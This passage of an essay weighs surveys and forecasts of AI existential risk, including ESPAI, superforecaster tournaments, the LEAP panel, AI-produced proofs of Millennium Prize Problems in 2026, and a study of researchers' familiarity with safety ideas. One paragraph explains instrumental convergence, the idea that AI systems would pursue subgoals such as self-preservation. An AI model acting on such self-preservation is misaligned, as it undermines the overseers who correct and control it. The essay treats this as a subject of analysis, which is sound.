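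That leaves personal judgment. People might reasonably trust the judgment of someone with a good forecasting record, but nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability, and another who does the same except that they never answer below 1%. The two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. By their calculation, the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

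These numbers are so large partly because few of the events are rare. A test that used only rare events would be much shorter. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result, so the estimates are probably too high. The main obstacle is again the missing reference class, because a good record on 300 floods and factory fires wouldn't show that someone can judge the risk from AI.

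Grace and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that experts have often made poor forecasts in their own fields, and that ESPAI's respondents disagree too much for many of them to be close to the truth. But they add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. It doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, however many people answer. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share such a mistake, because many of them joined the field believing that AI can change the world and so may be too ready to expect extreme outcomes. That is plausible, but researchers also have a reason to err the other way, since few people like to think their own work is dangerous. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

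Another of the essay's explanations for inflated estimates doesn't apply to ESPAI, because ESPAI doesn't score its respondents. The explanation is that under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to answer too high than too low.

### Two forecasts about mathematics

ESPAI's respondents have a track record of forecasting what AI can do. In 2023 they forecast when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced AI labs could manage the task within a year if it chose to. Two of the tasks concerned research mathematics.

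For one of them, an AI would receive a list of long-standing unsolved problems and have to "solve one without more input from humans". The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The combined forecast was an even chance that AI could do this within 27 years, by about 2050. The other task was to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems that top journals would publish. Respondents gave that an even chance within 22 years, by about 2045.

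AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem less than three years after the survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, which OpenAI also released in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems, which he found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The article also reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems with AI since September.

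| Task | Even chance in the 2023 forecast | What AI had done by December 2026 | What the wording also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem from a list | About 2050 | Produced or helped produce proofs for two Millennium Prize Problems | No further human input |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | About 2045 | Helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems | Coming up with the theorems as well |

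OpenAI's work came very close to the first task. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026) reports that the company ran its system on all six open problems, then concentrated its computing power on Navier–Stokes when that looked promising. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once, and they had a solution about 88 hours after the project began. But OpenAI's researchers helped by passing key ideas between groups of agents, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026).

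The Riemann proof involved more human direction. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he did not fully command.

A strict judge could therefore say that AI hasn't yet done either task exactly as the survey described it. People had also already posed the problems it solved, so we don't yet know how well it can choose new theorems. But the survey asked what a leading lab could achieve within a year if it tried, and it would be very hard to argue now that solving a famous problem unaided is still more than twenty years away.

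### What the early results show

A forecast of a 50% chance of success by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't prove it wrong. The two mathematical tasks attract attention because AI did well at them. A fair assessment would cover all 39 tasks, including folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house.

Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

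Even so, the error in mathematics is large. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either mathematical task, so they misjudged which abilities would be hard as well as how fast AI would improve. This is a good reason to distrust their dates for other difficult intellectual work, but a weaker reason to distrust their dates for HLMI, which would have to do every human task, including physical ones.

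Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, but faster progress does affect the answer to a question with a time limit. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 70% chance that HLMI will arrive within a century, and a 7% risk of catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, the risk within a century is 70% × 7%, or about 5%. If recent progress makes this person certain that HLMI will arrive in time, the answer rises to 7%.

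It can't rise further unless the 7% changes, and an early date could move that figure in either direction. People would have less time to learn how to control HLMI, but AI that can do original research might help them. Respondents to the five-outcome question are told to assume that HLMI will exist, so an earlier date doesn't directly affect their answers.

People drew very different conclusions from the Riemann proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article also considers that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. We can't tell from the proof which view is right, because nobody had agreed beforehand how much more dangerous an AI would be if it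 could find one.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows that people can predict AI's abilities well but its effects badly. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Three-quarters of them gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. The respondents accurately predicted AI's results on several tests of ability. For example, their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

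Their forecasts of AI's effects were much less accurate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, although they looked only a year ahead. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for AI helping people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did. Human extinction would also be an effect of AI, and it would be much harder to forecast.

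### What trained forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on politics and world events. They put the risk from AI far lower than the specialists did. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
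|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | – | 2% | – |
| General existential-risk experts | – | 4.75% | – |

ESPAI's direct questions also include permanent disempowerment, so its 5% is not directly comparable with the AI experts' 3%. The 3% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10% according to Grace and colleagues. The superforecasters' interval is 0.1% to 0.75%.

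The tournament lasted for months and participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. AI as Normal Technology reports that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' reasons and found that even the best forecasters were mostly speculating, as other people do.

The institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, the experts' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but it happened in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these questions and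 how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

Superforecasters did worse than the specialists at forecasting AI, which weakens the argument that their estimates deserve more trust because of their record. That record comes mainly from other subjects. If they put the risk at 0.38% partly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimate. If they gave a low figure because they think people will keep powerful AI under control, these early results hardly affect it.

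The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters since June 2025. In its 2025 waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published a proof of one of these problems about a year later. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2026, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

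Progress also came quickly during the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the length of software task that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

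By then the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. Asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming most ever do, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and experts gave 2050. Superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than experts had since the first wave. The panel rates impact on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The average for superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and for experts it rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

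A technology can rank highly on this scale whether its effects are good or bad. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. These questions weren't about extinction, so the answers can't show whether superforecasters have also raised their estimates of that risk. Asking the panel the tournament's extinction question again would be a simple way to find out.

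### How well researchers know the arguments

Another reason to doubt researchers' estimates is that many have never studied the arguments about existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. This idea is central to many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

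People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the safety research, rather than because they have considered it and disagree. If so, many of the low estimates in ESPAI come from people who haven't heard the case for higher ones.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. Field gave participants a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article on AI, and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. The data were too weak to show that any of the texts changed people's minds. A few minutes of reading is much less than real study, but the experiment doesn't support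 the idea that explaining the arguments would make sceptics worried.

The survey also has a serious selection problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom about 10% responded, and acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors, but Field also contacted AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where the study took place. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. They are very familiar with the ideas and unusually worried, so even a small number of them could produce much of a correlation this weak. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without them.

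More than three-quarters of Field's participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, so we can infer little about how large someone thinks the danger is from a general statement of concern.

### What the estimates can support

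In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for collecting these rough estimates, and they support different conclusions. The first is that the estimates disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is clearly right. In 2023, about 1,000 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That would still be true even if everyone who ignored the survey thought there was no danger.

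Many people who know the technology see a problem, so nobody can reassure the public by saying that only outsiders take the danger seriously. Their concern is also a good reason to investigate. It doesn't show that they are right or that 5% is close to the true figure, because even a thousand people can share a mistake.

Her other reason is that every policy on AI already depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, they say a government that restricts the open release of AI models would burden the people and companies who benefit from those models, and would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

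They also claim that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can confidently call such policies unnecessary either. He was happy to accept the essay's proposal that governments choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates.

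Englander's reply is correct, but the disagreement is also about who has to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think whoever wants to restrict AI must justify the restriction. That rule is sound when people risk only their own interests, but less convincing when a company's project might endanger everyone else, because they haven't agreed to the risk and could reasonably ask the company for its evidence.

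How much the exact probability matters depends on what a policy costs. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government considers a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, so the AI experts' estimate of 3% would justify it but the superforecasters' 0.38% wouldn't. If the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and both estimates would justify it.

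The surveys can help justify cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents or paying for research on how to control AI. They are a poor basis for expensive and disputed measures, where the decision may depend on whether the risk is 0.4% or 5%. A government considering such measures would need the kind of careful risk analysis that Dietterich asked for, including tests of how AI systems behave when people try to control them.
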